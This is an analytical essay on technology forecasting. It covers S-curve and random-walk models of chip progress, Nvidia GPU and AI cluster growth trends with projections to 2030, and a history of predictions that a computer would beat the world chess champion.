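Both laws assume that past rates persist. Farmer and Lafond found several clear changes of trend in their records, but argue that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Their error ranges allow for breaks on average across many technologies, but someone forecasting a single technology can't use them to tell whether its trend is about to end.

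Forecasters can try to account for the end of a trend by fitting an S-curve, in which growth starts out exponential, slows as it approaches a ceiling and then stops. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the computing needs of genetics, describes decades of exponential progress in chips as several S-curves added together, one for each wave of innovation. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, tested this idea on the number of transistors per square millimetre, using the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, first from Fairchild Semiconductor and then from Intel.

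Their formula adds up logistic curves, the standard mathematical form of an S-curve:

density = sum over the waves of C / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Each wave has its own ceiling C, growth rate r and midpoint t₀, when it reaches half its ceiling. A wave takes ln(81)/r years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The models were compared by AICc, a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with each added parameter, so lower is better.

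| Model | What the fit gives | AICc |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential with one change of rate | Doubling every 17 months, then every 33 months from 1973 | −26 |
| Two S-curves | Midpoints in 1979 and 2008 | −40 |
| Six S-curves | Tenfold growth in about six years, then at least three nearly flat years | −46 |

The six-wave model has 18 parameters for at most 55 yearly observations. AICc penalises extra parameters, but a model that scores well on old data can still forecast badly, as the formula that Nagy and colleagues dropped did. Burg and Ausubel did not test their curves on years left out of the fit. For chips after 2013 they had only unofficial estimates, which they thought consistent with the model. Some of the ceilings in their tables, which are the numbers a forecaster most needs, lie outside their own confidence intervals, apparently because of misprints.

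They also did not compare the S-curves with a random walk. They rejected the exponential partly because the data stayed above or below the fitted line for years at a time. Such long runs are evidence against a straight line with independent noise each year, but they are normal in a random walk with drift. Some of the six waves may be real changes in technology, and others may be runs of good and bad years.

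Neither approach would have given warning that clock speeds were about to stall in 2004. Chip density wouldn't have either, because on Burg and Ausubel's fit it was partway through a growth wave that reached its midpoint in 2008.

The random-walk formula would have done little better with clock speeds. The 20-fold rise in frequency from 1991 to 2001 is an average increase of 0.30 a year in the natural logarithm. Two endpoints aren't enough to estimate K, but Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more volatile, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate, which suggests a K of about 0.25. A 2001 forecast for 2010 would then have centred on 30 GHz, as Gelsinger's did, with a 95% range from 2 GHz to about 420 GHz. For 2022, the range would have started at 5.7 GHz, just below the 5.8 GHz that Intel reached. The formula would therefore have covered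 one of the worst failures in computer forecasting only because its range was too wide to be of much use.

Clock speeds may have been steadier than this borrowed figure suggests. With a K of 0.10, the range for 2010 would have started at about 10 GHz, and the actual speed would have fallen below it. A forecaster would then have had statistical evidence of a break in the trend, but only after it had happened.

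Fitting an S-curve to clock speeds in 2001 would not have helped either. A logistic curve is almost the same as an exponential when it is far below its ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, it still grows at nine tenths of its original rate, and ordinary yearly shocks would hide the difference. Clock speed growth had sped up just before 2001, so the data contained no sign of an approaching ceiling. *Beyond S-curves* (2022), which tests neural networks as an alternative, warns that forecasts from an assumed curve become much less accurate when the assumption is wrong.

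The evidence so far suggests that more data about the industry does not help forecasters predict a coming change. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested 2,393 predictions, covering 2005 to 2023, of whether the best available technology would advance in a given year. One model used four measures of the technology's past record. Adding twenty indicators about the products on the market made the predictions less accurate in most years, and the higher probabilities were too high. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* and found no method that researchers generally accept as the best.

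### Adding physical limits by judgement

The useful warning about clock speed came from engineers who knew about leakage, which can't be seen in a curve fitted to past frequencies. A forecaster can add such knowledge separately, by estimating the probability that the trend will break and describing what would happen if it did.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the cost of a transistor will stop falling after five years. If the trend continues, the chance that the cost falls less than 16-fold in ten years is 2.5%. If it stops, the chance is about 63%, because the central forecast is then only the 12-fold fall of the first five years. Weighting the two cases by 80% and 20% gives about 15%. A modest doubt about the trend thus makes a very poor outcome six times as likely, a much larger effect than that of choosing a different θ or choosing between time and production.

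This method is weak because the 20% has no track record and engineers have often got past announced limits. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reviews limits in manufacturing, energy, space, design and algorithms, including some that engineers circumvented. For instance, chip makers found optical techniques for printing features smaller than the wavelength of the light they used. Someone who had cut every forecast of transistor density at each such obstacle would have been too pessimistic for decades.

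Markov distinguishes loose limits from tight ones. Burg and Ausubel note that the ultimate physical limits lie many orders of magnitude beyond current chips. These limits are loose, so forecasters can't use them to date a slowdown in the next ten or twenty years. A tight limit lies close to what engineers already do, but it often applies to only one way of building a device. The leakage limit was tight and applied to every ordinary transistor, whatever its material, so forecasters in 2001 should have given it a high probability. They should give a lower probability to a limit that depends on a particular light source or insulator, because engineers can replace those parts.

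## How are forecasts made for AI chips and the clusters built from them?

Most of the forecasts so far concerned a single processor, but forecasters of AI computing usually predict the power of a cluster, a group of chips in one place that work on the same job. One chip is far too slow for training, the stage in which computers adjust an AI model to fit large amounts of data. In July 2026, the largest training run with a public estimate was still that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, one H100 would need about 40,000 years for the Grok 4 run, and 200,000 would need 72 days.

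The calculation multiplies four factors:

total computation = speed per chip × number of chips × share of peak speed achieved × running time

Epoch AI fitted a trend to each factor for the largest training runs since 2018. The shares in the table are calculated from the logarithms of the growth rates, because the factors multiply.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of total growth | What it mainly depends on |
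|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41-fold | 27% | Engineering |
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 41% | Spending |
| Running time | 1.53-fold | 33% | Developers' patience |
| Share of peak speed achieved | about 1.1-fold | left out | Software, memory and connections |

Epoch AI left out the share of peak speed because it had estimates for only 22 models. The growth rates of the other three factors multiply to 3.6-fold a year, while the trend in total computation is 4.2-fold a year. The figures differ because the data have different gaps for each factor.

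Only speed per chip resembles the quantities in the older roadmaps. Two of the other factors, the share of peak speed achieved and running time, have limits. AI training typically reaches 20% to 70% of peak speed, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, so a developer now at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5. Running time is limited because a developer in a very long run must keep using the chips and methods it started with, and a competitor who starts later with better ones can finish sooner. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% range from 2025 to 2029. If running time then stops growing and nothing else changes, growth in total computation falls from 4.2-fold to about 2.7-fold a year.

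### How fast single chips improve

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of speed per chip. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does many arithmetic operations in parallel. Chipmakers designed GPUs to draw images, but AI models need the same kind of arithmetic. The paper covers 102 GPUs that Nvidia released for data centres from 2007 to 2025 and fits an exponential curve to each quantity. It uses the peak speeds in Nvidia's documents because no single test program exists for chips from the whole period. The last column extends each trend for ten years.

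| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit numbers | 62.3% | 1.43 | 127-fold |
| Speed, 32-bit numbers | 51.4% | 1.67 | 63-fold |
| Speed, 64-bit numbers, GPUs with many 64-bit units | 40.1% | 2.05 | 29-fold |
| Speed, 64-bit numbers, GPUs with few such units | 20.1% | 3.79 | 6-fold |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.29 | 8.2-fold |
| Memory bandwidth (data moved per second) | 22.6% | 3.41 | 7.6-fold |
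| Price at release | 14.8% | 5.03 | 4-fold |
| Power | 4.6% | 15 | 1.6-fold |

The price trend is the least certain because Nvidia seldom publishes official prices for these chips. The researchers had to leave about a third of the chips out of their price calculations.

A GPU can only calculate with numbers that have arrived from memory. If 16-bit speed grows 127-fold in ten years and memory bandwidth grows 7.6-fold, a program must do about 17 times as many operations on each byte it fetches to keep the chip as busy as before. Programs that multiply large tables of numbers can often do this, because they use each number many times. A program that uses each number only once or twice would run only about eight times faster after ten years, because memory bandwidth would limit its speed. Engineers call this limit the memory wall. A forecaster who projects peak speed and assumes that programs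 will reach a constant share of it is assuming that programmers and chip designers will keep finding ways to work around this limit.

A chip's 64-bit speed depends heavily on what the maker chooses to put on the chip. Scientists use 64-bit numbers where rounding errors matter, but AI developers don't need them. Nvidia's 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since, because the company gave the space to low-precision units. AMD's best GPU of 2025 was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's on 64-bit numbers. No physical limit caused Nvidia's decline, and no one could have predicted it from a trend in transistor density.

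Del Sozzo and colleagues also fitted trends to the fastest GPU of each year. Its 16-bit speed grew 68.7% a year, slightly faster than the trend for all 102 chips. But its price grew 22.7% a year, and its power grew 8.6% a year to reach 1,100 watts in 2025, so even speed per chip depends partly on spending. Across all the chips, 16-bit speed per dollar grew 40.8% a year, doubling about every two years.

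### The precision problem

Nvidia itself claims much faster progress. Under "Huang's law", which journalists named after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, GPUs became about 1,000 times faster at AI work in eight years. The version Nvidia presented in 2024 shows a rise from 19 trillion operations a second for the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 trillion for the B200 of 2024. That is growth of 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years.

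The P100 figure is for operations on 16-bit numbers, while the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of about four. The B200 figure also assumes sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip half the work when at least two of every four numbers are zero. That accounts for another factor of two. Without these two factors, the gain is 132-fold, or 84% a year.

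In a 2023 talk, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down a slightly different thousandfold gain, made over ten years, into the product of four factors. *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt's article for Nvidia's blog, lists them as 16 from simpler number formats, 12.5 from more complex instructions, 2.5 from better manufacturing and 2 from sparsity. Better manufacturing contributed surprisingly little, since doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given a 32-fold gain over the same decade.

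The gains from simpler number formats can't continue for long. A designer can halve a 4-bit format only twice before reaching a single bit, and each halving makes the arithmetic less accurate. Dally still expected Huang's law to hold, partly through even simpler formats. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider this implausible. They seem to be right, because two more halvings would yield about a factor of four, which is less than two years of growth at the rate of Huang's law.

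Their own 16-bit series has a milder form of the same problem. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the researchers used the 32-bit speed for older chips. The new 16-bit hardware and the 2017 addition of Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small tables of numbers in one step, together raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. As a rough correction, removing that factor of ten from 18 years of growth at 62.3% a year leaves about 43% a year, or a doubling in just under two years. The 62.3% rate describes what buyers got, but a forecaster who extends it assumes that Nvidia will find another improvement as large as Tensor Cores.

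### Why other datasets give slower rates

Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Epoch AI's earlier work found growth of only 36% a year for 16-bit speed and 28% for 32-bit speed. At 36% a year, speed grows 22-fold in ten years instead of 127-fold. The estimates differ for two reasons. Epoch AI covered 170 devices, including desktop chips and products from other makers, many of which AI developers rarely use. It also kept Tensor Cores separate from ordinary arithmetic units, so it did not count the switch to Tensor Cores as growth. The two groups nearly agree on growth in 32-bit speed per dollar, at 31% and 30% a year.

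Del Sozzo and colleagues are right that a trend for AI should give more weight to the chips that AI developers buy. But Epoch AI's separation of the two kinds of unit is safer for forecasting, because it leaves out a one-time jump. The effect of that jump is visible in Epoch AI's own study of training runs, where speed per chip grew 1.4-fold a year in data starting in 2018, but 1.6-fold in data starting in 2017, the year Tensor Cores appeared.

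### How fast clusters grow

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is the main source for clusters. It compiles public information on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and fits trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. Computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, as the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew about 1.6-fold a year. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year and electrical power requirements 2.0-fold.

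These rates can be used to estimate roughly how much of the growth comes from engineering and how much from spending. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and cost grows 1.9-fold, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 70% of the growth in computing power. If budgets stopped rising but engineers kept improving chips at the same rate, computing power would double about every two and a half years instead of every nine months.

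The trend fits the top ten machines better than it fits the record holder. In January 2019 the leader was Summit, a US government machine that cost about $200 million and ran at 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, a hardware cost of about $7 billion and 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The record therefore grew 57-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Growth was uneven, with a sevenfold rise in the five years to June 2024 and an eightfold rise in the next nine months. Pilz and colleagues found several machines from 2017 and 2018 well above their trend line, and they say including older systems would probably lower the estimated growth in chip numbers. Their data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing power, because companies often keep their clusters secret.

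More recent figures show faster growth at the largest data centres. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months. These rates, 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold a year, are based on only about two years of data and describe whole sites, which may contain more than one cluster.

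Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from an exceptional peak of about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI also sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant. The estimates rely partly on financial data. To count Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI divides the company's revenue by estimated prices, then checks the result against the totals that Nvidia has disclosed.

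### A forecast of where GPUs stop improving

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried to forecast when individual GPUs would stop getting faster. Their model, described in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, combines the past relation between a GPU's design and its speed with a limit on how small transistors can become, which they assumed to be about the size of a silicon atom. In the model, GPU speed plateaus between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers.

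The earliest predicted date for the plateau has not arrived, so nobody can judge the timing yet. Whether GPUs have reached the predicted speed depends on which circuits count. An H100 has 16,896 ordinary 32-bit units that each do two operations per cycle, and at 2 GHz they reach about 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, just below the predicted range. Its Tensor Cores process 32-bit numbers at about half their 16-bit speed, or 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is within the range. For the 2025 B300, halving Nvidia's 8-bit figure twice gives about 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s, slightly above the range. But Tensor Cores use a shortened format for 32-bit work, so a strict test could exclude them.

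Atomic size is also a very loose limit. In imec's roadmap, neighbouring transistor gates are still 39 nm apart in 2038, so shrinking may become impractical long before transistors reach the size the model assumes. If so, ordinary 32-bit speed could plateau at a level lower than the predicted range.

### A projection to 2030

Pilz and colleagues extrapolated their trends to June 2030, starting from Colossus. By then the leading cluster would have 2 million chips and run at 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, as fast as 20 million H100s. They gave no error range for the projection, and they doubted that one site could get enough power.

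Its June 2026 entry can already be compared with the largest data centre Epoch AI listed in July 2026. The last column gives the yearly growth needed to reach the 2030 projection from that data centre in four years.

| Quantity | Projected for June 2026 | Largest site, July 2026 | Projected for June 2030 | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, in H100s | 500,000 | 700,000 | 20 million | 2.3-fold |
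| Power | 600 MW | 1,100 MW | 9,000 MW | 1.7-fold |
| Cost | $14 billion | $35 billion | $200 billion | 1.5-fold |

After one year the projection was too low on every measure, by a factor of 1.4 for computing power, 1.8 for electrical power and 2.5 for cost. The real site therefore delivered less computing power per watt and per dollar than projected. Part of the cost gap may come from differing definitions, because Pilz and colleagues count only hardware and estimate that buildings add about $10 billion per gigawatt.

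For the 2030 cluster to reach 20 million H100s for $200 billion, computing power per dollar would have to grow 1.5-fold a year from now on. At the 1.3-fold rate of 2019 to 2025, the cluster would cost about $330 billion. The power estimate would change less, from 9 gigawatts to about 10, if computing power per watt kept growing at the 1.34-fold rate that Pilz and colleagues measured.

### Power, chips and money in late 2026

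When Pilz and colleagues wrote, nobody had publicly reported a data centre campus above one gigawatt. By November 2026 the computers at New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, could draw about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The record will pass 9 gigawatts in mid-2029 if it keeps doubling every 10 months, or in spring 2030 if it doubles every 13 months, as in the older data.

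That would take the output of about nine nuclear reactors at one site, and no existing industrial plant needs several gigawatts. Pilz and colleagues consider a 2-gigawatt cluster feasible in 2028 but expect permits, equipment shortages and local opposition to make a 9-gigawatt one very hard to build. Companies could instead divide a training run between sites, as Google and OpenAI have reportedly done. The forecast for the largest cluster would then be wrong even if total computing power stayed on trend, and forecasters would have to change their unit again, from the single cluster to all the computing power a company owns.

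The supply of processors looks less restrictive. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the world would make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030, so a cluster of 2 million would take between 1% and 27% of them. The range is wide mainly because they assumed production would grow between 1.3-fold and twofold a year, though their low and high figures for current production also differed by a factor of more than two. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate it would ship 2 million in under eight months.

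Each of those chips also needs memory, which the 2030 projection did not examine. Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that the shortage of memory chips, which has already driven up prices, could widen the gap between arithmetic and memory and slow AI development. However, some evidence suggests that hardware for running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, has improved faster than its arithmetic speed alone would indicate. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated the world's capacity to run agents with an index that counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. This capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Even so, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the supply.

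Money is the most important limit on the projection because spending produced most of the past growth. The Epoch Brief also reported that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, growing about 1.6-fold a year. If spending on the largest site grows at the same rate, it will rise from $35 billion to about $230 billion in 2030. That is more than the $200 billion in the projection but well short of the $330 billion that past gains in efficiency imply. It would buy the equivalent of about 14 million H100s instead of 20 million, and the site would reach 20 million only about six months late.

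Individual AI developers are increasing their spending faster than the cloud companies are. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications up to 3 December 2026, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Neither rate can last until 2030, because fourfold growth would raise Anthropic's spending from about $40 billion a year to roughly $10 trillion.

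### The missing figures for training runs

Researchers can observe a data centre from the outside, but not how much of it a company uses to train one model. No public estimate of training computation seems to have appeared for the closed frontier models of 2026, the leading systems whose developers keep the details private. Grok 4, released in July 2025, was still the largest known training run a year later, and no title in Epoch AI's list up to December includes a figure for a newer closed model.

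Epoch AI finds that training computation has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Extrapolating from Grok 4 at that rate gives about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP for mid-2026. The largest site in July 2026 could do almost exactly that much in 90 days at 40% of its peak speed, so the hardware for such a run existed, but whether anyone made one is unknown. Pilz and colleagues report that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned clusters were consistently about ten times as powerful as the largest known training runs required.

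## How did forecasters predict when a machine would beat the world chess champion?

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. People had been predicting the date of such a win for almost forty years. To get a date from hardware trends, a forecaster had to know how much better a program plays when it runs faster. Researchers could measure this in chess because players already had numerical ratings of strength and a program could be run at different speeds.

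From the late 1970s, forecasters estimated how much each doubling of hardware speed raised a chess program's rating, then used that estimate to convert the rating gap between the best program and the world champion into years. Faster hardware raises a program's rating because it lets the program examine more positions in the time it has for a move, and so look further ahead.

### From speed to search depth

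Chess organisations measure strength with Elo ratings. The difference between two players' ratings gives the expected score, the share of the points that the stronger player should win when a draw counts as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

Here x is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equal players expect 50% each, a player 200 points ahead expects 76%, and one 350 points ahead expects 88%. Solving for x turns a match score s into a rating difference:

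x = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

Regan writes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that a rating of 2200 marks a master and that the grandmaster title requires 2500. Kasparov was the first player to pass 2800.

A chess program chooses a move by working through possible continuations and scoring the positions at the end of each. Search depth is measured in plies, and one ply is a move by one side. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, put the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 38, so each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 38. Alpha-beta pruning reduces this growth. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse for it than one it has already examined, it can skip the other replies to that move. At best, this cuts the number of positions in a search of d plies from 38^d to about 38^(d/2), so each extra ply multiplies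 the work by the square root of 38, or about six.

A tournament player has about three minutes for each move. The number of plies a machine can search is therefore roughly

depth = log(positions per second × 180) / log 6

The table applies this to four machines. Belle was a chess computer at Bell Laboratories, and the Chessprogramming wiki gives its speed. Deep Thought was the student project that grew into Deep Blue.

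| Machine | Positions per second | Positions in three minutes | Plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, 1981 | 160,000 | 29 million | 9.6 |
| Deep Thought, 1990 | 750,000 | 135 million | 10.4 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | about 200 million | 36 billion | 13.6 |
| Deep Thought's successor, as planned in 1990 | 1 billion | 180 billion | 14.5 |

Hsu and colleagues expected the planned machine to search "14 or 15 plies deep in most cases", which agrees with the formula. Real searches are less uniform in depth because programs follow captures and forcing moves further than quiet ones.

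### The Belle experiments

In the late 1970s the computer scientist Monty Newborn compared the number of positions that different programs searched in three minutes with their tournament results. He suggested that doubling a program's speed adds about 100 rating points. But the programs differed in more than speed, so a fast one might also have had better chess knowledge.

Ken Thompson, who built Belle with Joe Condon, avoided this problem by making Belle play against itself. Heinz (2000) describes both of Thompson's experiments in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*. In the first, published in 1982, one copy of the program searched one ply deeper than the other. Thompson ran five matches of 20 games, from 4 plies against 3 up to 8 against 7. In the first match, the deeper version scored 16 points out of 20, or 80%, which corresponds to a difference of 241 rating points. The average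 gain over all five matches was 246 points per ply.

In the second experiment, published in 1983, Condon and Thompson used six versions that searched from 4 to 9 plies. Each version played 20 games against every other, for 300 games in all. Each extra ply added an average of 217 rating points, though there were slight signs that the gain shrank at greater depths.

The first result agrees with Newborn's rule. If searching one more ply takes 5.5 times the computation, it requires log₂ 5.5 = 2.46 doublings of speed, or 246 points at 100 points per doubling. The second result gives 88 points per doubling.

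The agreement is closer than the data justify. Heinz calculates the standard error of a score s over n games as √(s(1 − s)/n). If one side scores 75% in 20 games, the 95% confidence interval is 56% to 94%, which corresponds to a rating advantage of about 40 to 480 points. Even if all 100 games of the first experiment are treated as one sample, the gain could be from about 170 to 350 points a ply. The formula slightly overstates the error when there are many draws, but matches of 20 games were too short to show whether the gain was shrinking. In *Suggested chess experiment* (Arsenault, 1999), a newsgroup discussion, Heinz wrote that measuring a difference of 40 to 50 points takes about 1,000 games.

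He then ran such an experiment with Fritz 6, a commercial program, which played 14,650 games against itself.

| Plies | Games | Score of the deeper version | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 71.5% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 72.5% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 68.8% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 66.4% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 65.6% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 64.1% | 101 |
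| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 61.9% | 84 |

The gain from an extra ply fell by half between 7 and 12 plies. Heinz found with 95% confidence that the gain was smaller at 9 to 12 plies than at 6 to 8. As depth increased, the deeper version won less often and drew more, but it did not lose more often.

These figures show that a forecaster could not safely assume a constant gain per ply. They don't convert directly into points per doubling, because Fritz searched more selectively than Belle and needed less extra computation for each ply. Playing a program against itself may also exaggerate the gain to expect against a human champion, who has different strengths. Both versions evaluate positions the same way, so the deeper search covers nearly everything the shallower one does and a little more.

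### Turning a rating gap into a date

The date follows from three numbers:

years = (points needed / points per doubling) × doubling time

In 1990 Deep Thought had a US Chess Federation rating of 2552. Hsu and colleagues put Kasparov's record rating at about 2900 on their scale, so the gap was about 350 points. The table starts from mid-1990 and uses three estimates of the rating gain per doubling of computation. For the middle estimate, the 200 points that Hsu and colleagues reported for each extra ply are divided by 2.58, because a ply takes six times the computation, or 2.58 doublings.

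| Points per doubling | Speed doubles every 18 months | Speed doubles every 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 years (1995) | 7 years (1997) |
| 77 | 6.8 years (1997) | 9.1 years (1999) |
| 40 | 13.1 years (2003) | 17.5 years (2008) |

Assuming a gain of 40 rating points per doubling of computer speed instead of 100 makes the predicted wait 2.5 times as long, while assuming that speed doubles every 24 months instead of every 18 makes it only a third longer. The rating gain per doubling was therefore a much larger source of error than the exact form of Moore's law, and it was also the number researchers had measured least well at the search depths that mattered.

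The calculation also leaves out money. A team with a larger budget can use many chips at once instead of waiting for faster ones. Hsu and colleagues planned to combine 1,000 chips and expected them to work at least 300 times as fast as one. A 300-fold speedup equals 8.2 doublings, or about twelve years of progress at 18 months per doubling.

### The forecasts of 1958 and 1968

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, made the best-known early forecast. They wrote in 1958 that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" unless the rules barred it, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, a page that tracks AI predictions. Deep Blue beat the world champion 39 years later.

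Programs of the time were at the level of a human beginner. A rating curve in Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998) starts at 800 in 1956 and passes 2700 in 1997, a rise of about 46 points a year. To reach 2700 by 1968, programs would have had to gain about 190 points a year from 1958. Simon and Newell could not have done this calculation with confidence, because they had no record of progress to extrapolate from.

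Ten years later David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. Levy recalls offering to bet the AI researcher John McCarthy £500, and McCarthy's colleague Donald Michie took half of the bet (Levy and Newborn 1982, in *The Levy Bet*). Regan names Newell as the opponent, but Levy's account is better evidence. Levy won, beating Chess 4.7, a Northwestern University program, by 4½ to 1½ in 1978, according to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*.

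Levy was right about those ten years but too confident about what would follow. Around 1973 he wrote that no program was likely to become an International Master, the title below grandmaster, before the end of the century. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* recounts that he thought an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. But in 1988 the program Hitech passed 2400, the rating required for the International Master title, and in 1989 Deep Thought beat Levy himself 4–0.

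### Forecasts from measured progress

Levy later changed his method, and in 1986 he plotted the best tournament performances of programs by year. His curve pointed to a computer champion in 1994, according to a March 1993 newsgroup discussion in which Edwards (1993) took part. Edwards, who had won an earlier bet on Hitech's rating, had now bet that a program would reach champion level by the end of 1995.

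These accounts don't seem to include a date from Newborn himself, but his rule implies one. The Northwestern program passed a rating of 2000 in 1979. Bobby Fischer's peak of 2785 was 785 points higher, which is 7.85 doublings at 100 points each. At 18 months per doubling, a program would have reached that level in about 1991. Thompson later recalled making a rough calculation in the early 1980s, without a date, that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. Deep Blue's search depth turned out to be close to that.

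Many experts remained unconvinced that a machine would beat the world champion. A panel at a computing conference in 1984 could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In January 1988 Kasparov said "No way" when asked whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. Ten months later Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title. In a 1989 interview translated in *Chess and Computers*, Kasparov still called the idea of a computer champion ridiculous.

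Larsen's defeat led to a series of forecasts that a machine would beat the world champion within a few years. Hans Berliner, who led the Hitech project, expected a machine stronger than Kasparov within three years, according to the newspaper column *'Deep Thought' in chess*. The column wrongly called him the head of the Deep Thought project, so its report of his views may also be unreliable. COMPUTE!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) reported that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery expected a computer champion within four years.

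Hsu and colleagues, who were building a chess machine, gave the most detailed argument. They planned to raise its speed from 750,000 to a billion positions a second, a factor of 1,333. Each extra ply takes six times the computation, so the machine could search four plies deeper. At 200 rating points a ply, that would add 800 points. They expected a rating of about 3400, 500 points above Kasparov's record, and thought the machine might win "perhaps as soon as 1992". Kasparov replied that such a machine might beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!"

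Berliner and his colleagues concluded instead, in a 1990 paper, that deeper search without more knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. They had played Hitech against Lotech, a version that lacked some of its chess knowledge, such as how to judge king safety. Searching 9 plies, Lotech scored 9½ points out of 16 against Hitech searching 6 plies, but only 2 out of 16 against Hitech searching 8.

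Ray Kurzweil predicted in a 1990 book that a computer would beat the champion by 1998, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*. A simple trend in ratings gives the same date, though he may not have used it. The first program to play like an average tournament player, rated about 1500, appeared in 1966. Deep Thought was rated 2552 in 1990, so ratings had risen by an average of 44 points a year. At that rate, gaining another 350 points would take eight years, until 1998.

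In the *Speculation* section of a textbook on parallel computing, Robinson (1995) uses a lower gain per doubling, 40 rating points, to estimate how strong a machine engineers could build within five years of 1990. The calculation starts from 500,000 positions a second and multiplies by 30 for better chips and by 250 for about 1,000 processors, which gives 3.75 billion. That increase is almost 13 doublings, which add about 515 points, for a rating near 3000. Robinson calls this a "naive extrapolation" and warns that the best humans might find ways to exploit the machine's unbalanced style.

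### How the forecasts compared with 1997

Deep Blue won the 1997 match by 3½ to 2½. It used 480 specialised chips and examined about 200 million positions a second, according to *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999). The table compares each forecaster's predicted wait with the actual time until this win. The poll is one mentioned in the 1993 newsgroup discussion.

| Forecaster | Made in | Predicted date | Predicted wait (years) | Actual wait (years) |
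|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | by 1968 | 10 | 39 |
| Levy | 1986 | 1994 | 8 | 11 |
| Berliner | 1989 | by 1992 | 3 | 8 |
| Poll of 43 people, mean answer | 1989 | 2005 | 16 | 8 |
| Adams | 1990 | by 1994 | 4 | 7 |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | perhaps 1992 | 2 | 7 |
| Robinson | about 1990 | 1995, for a rating near 3000 | 5 | 7 |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | by 1998 | 8 | 7 |

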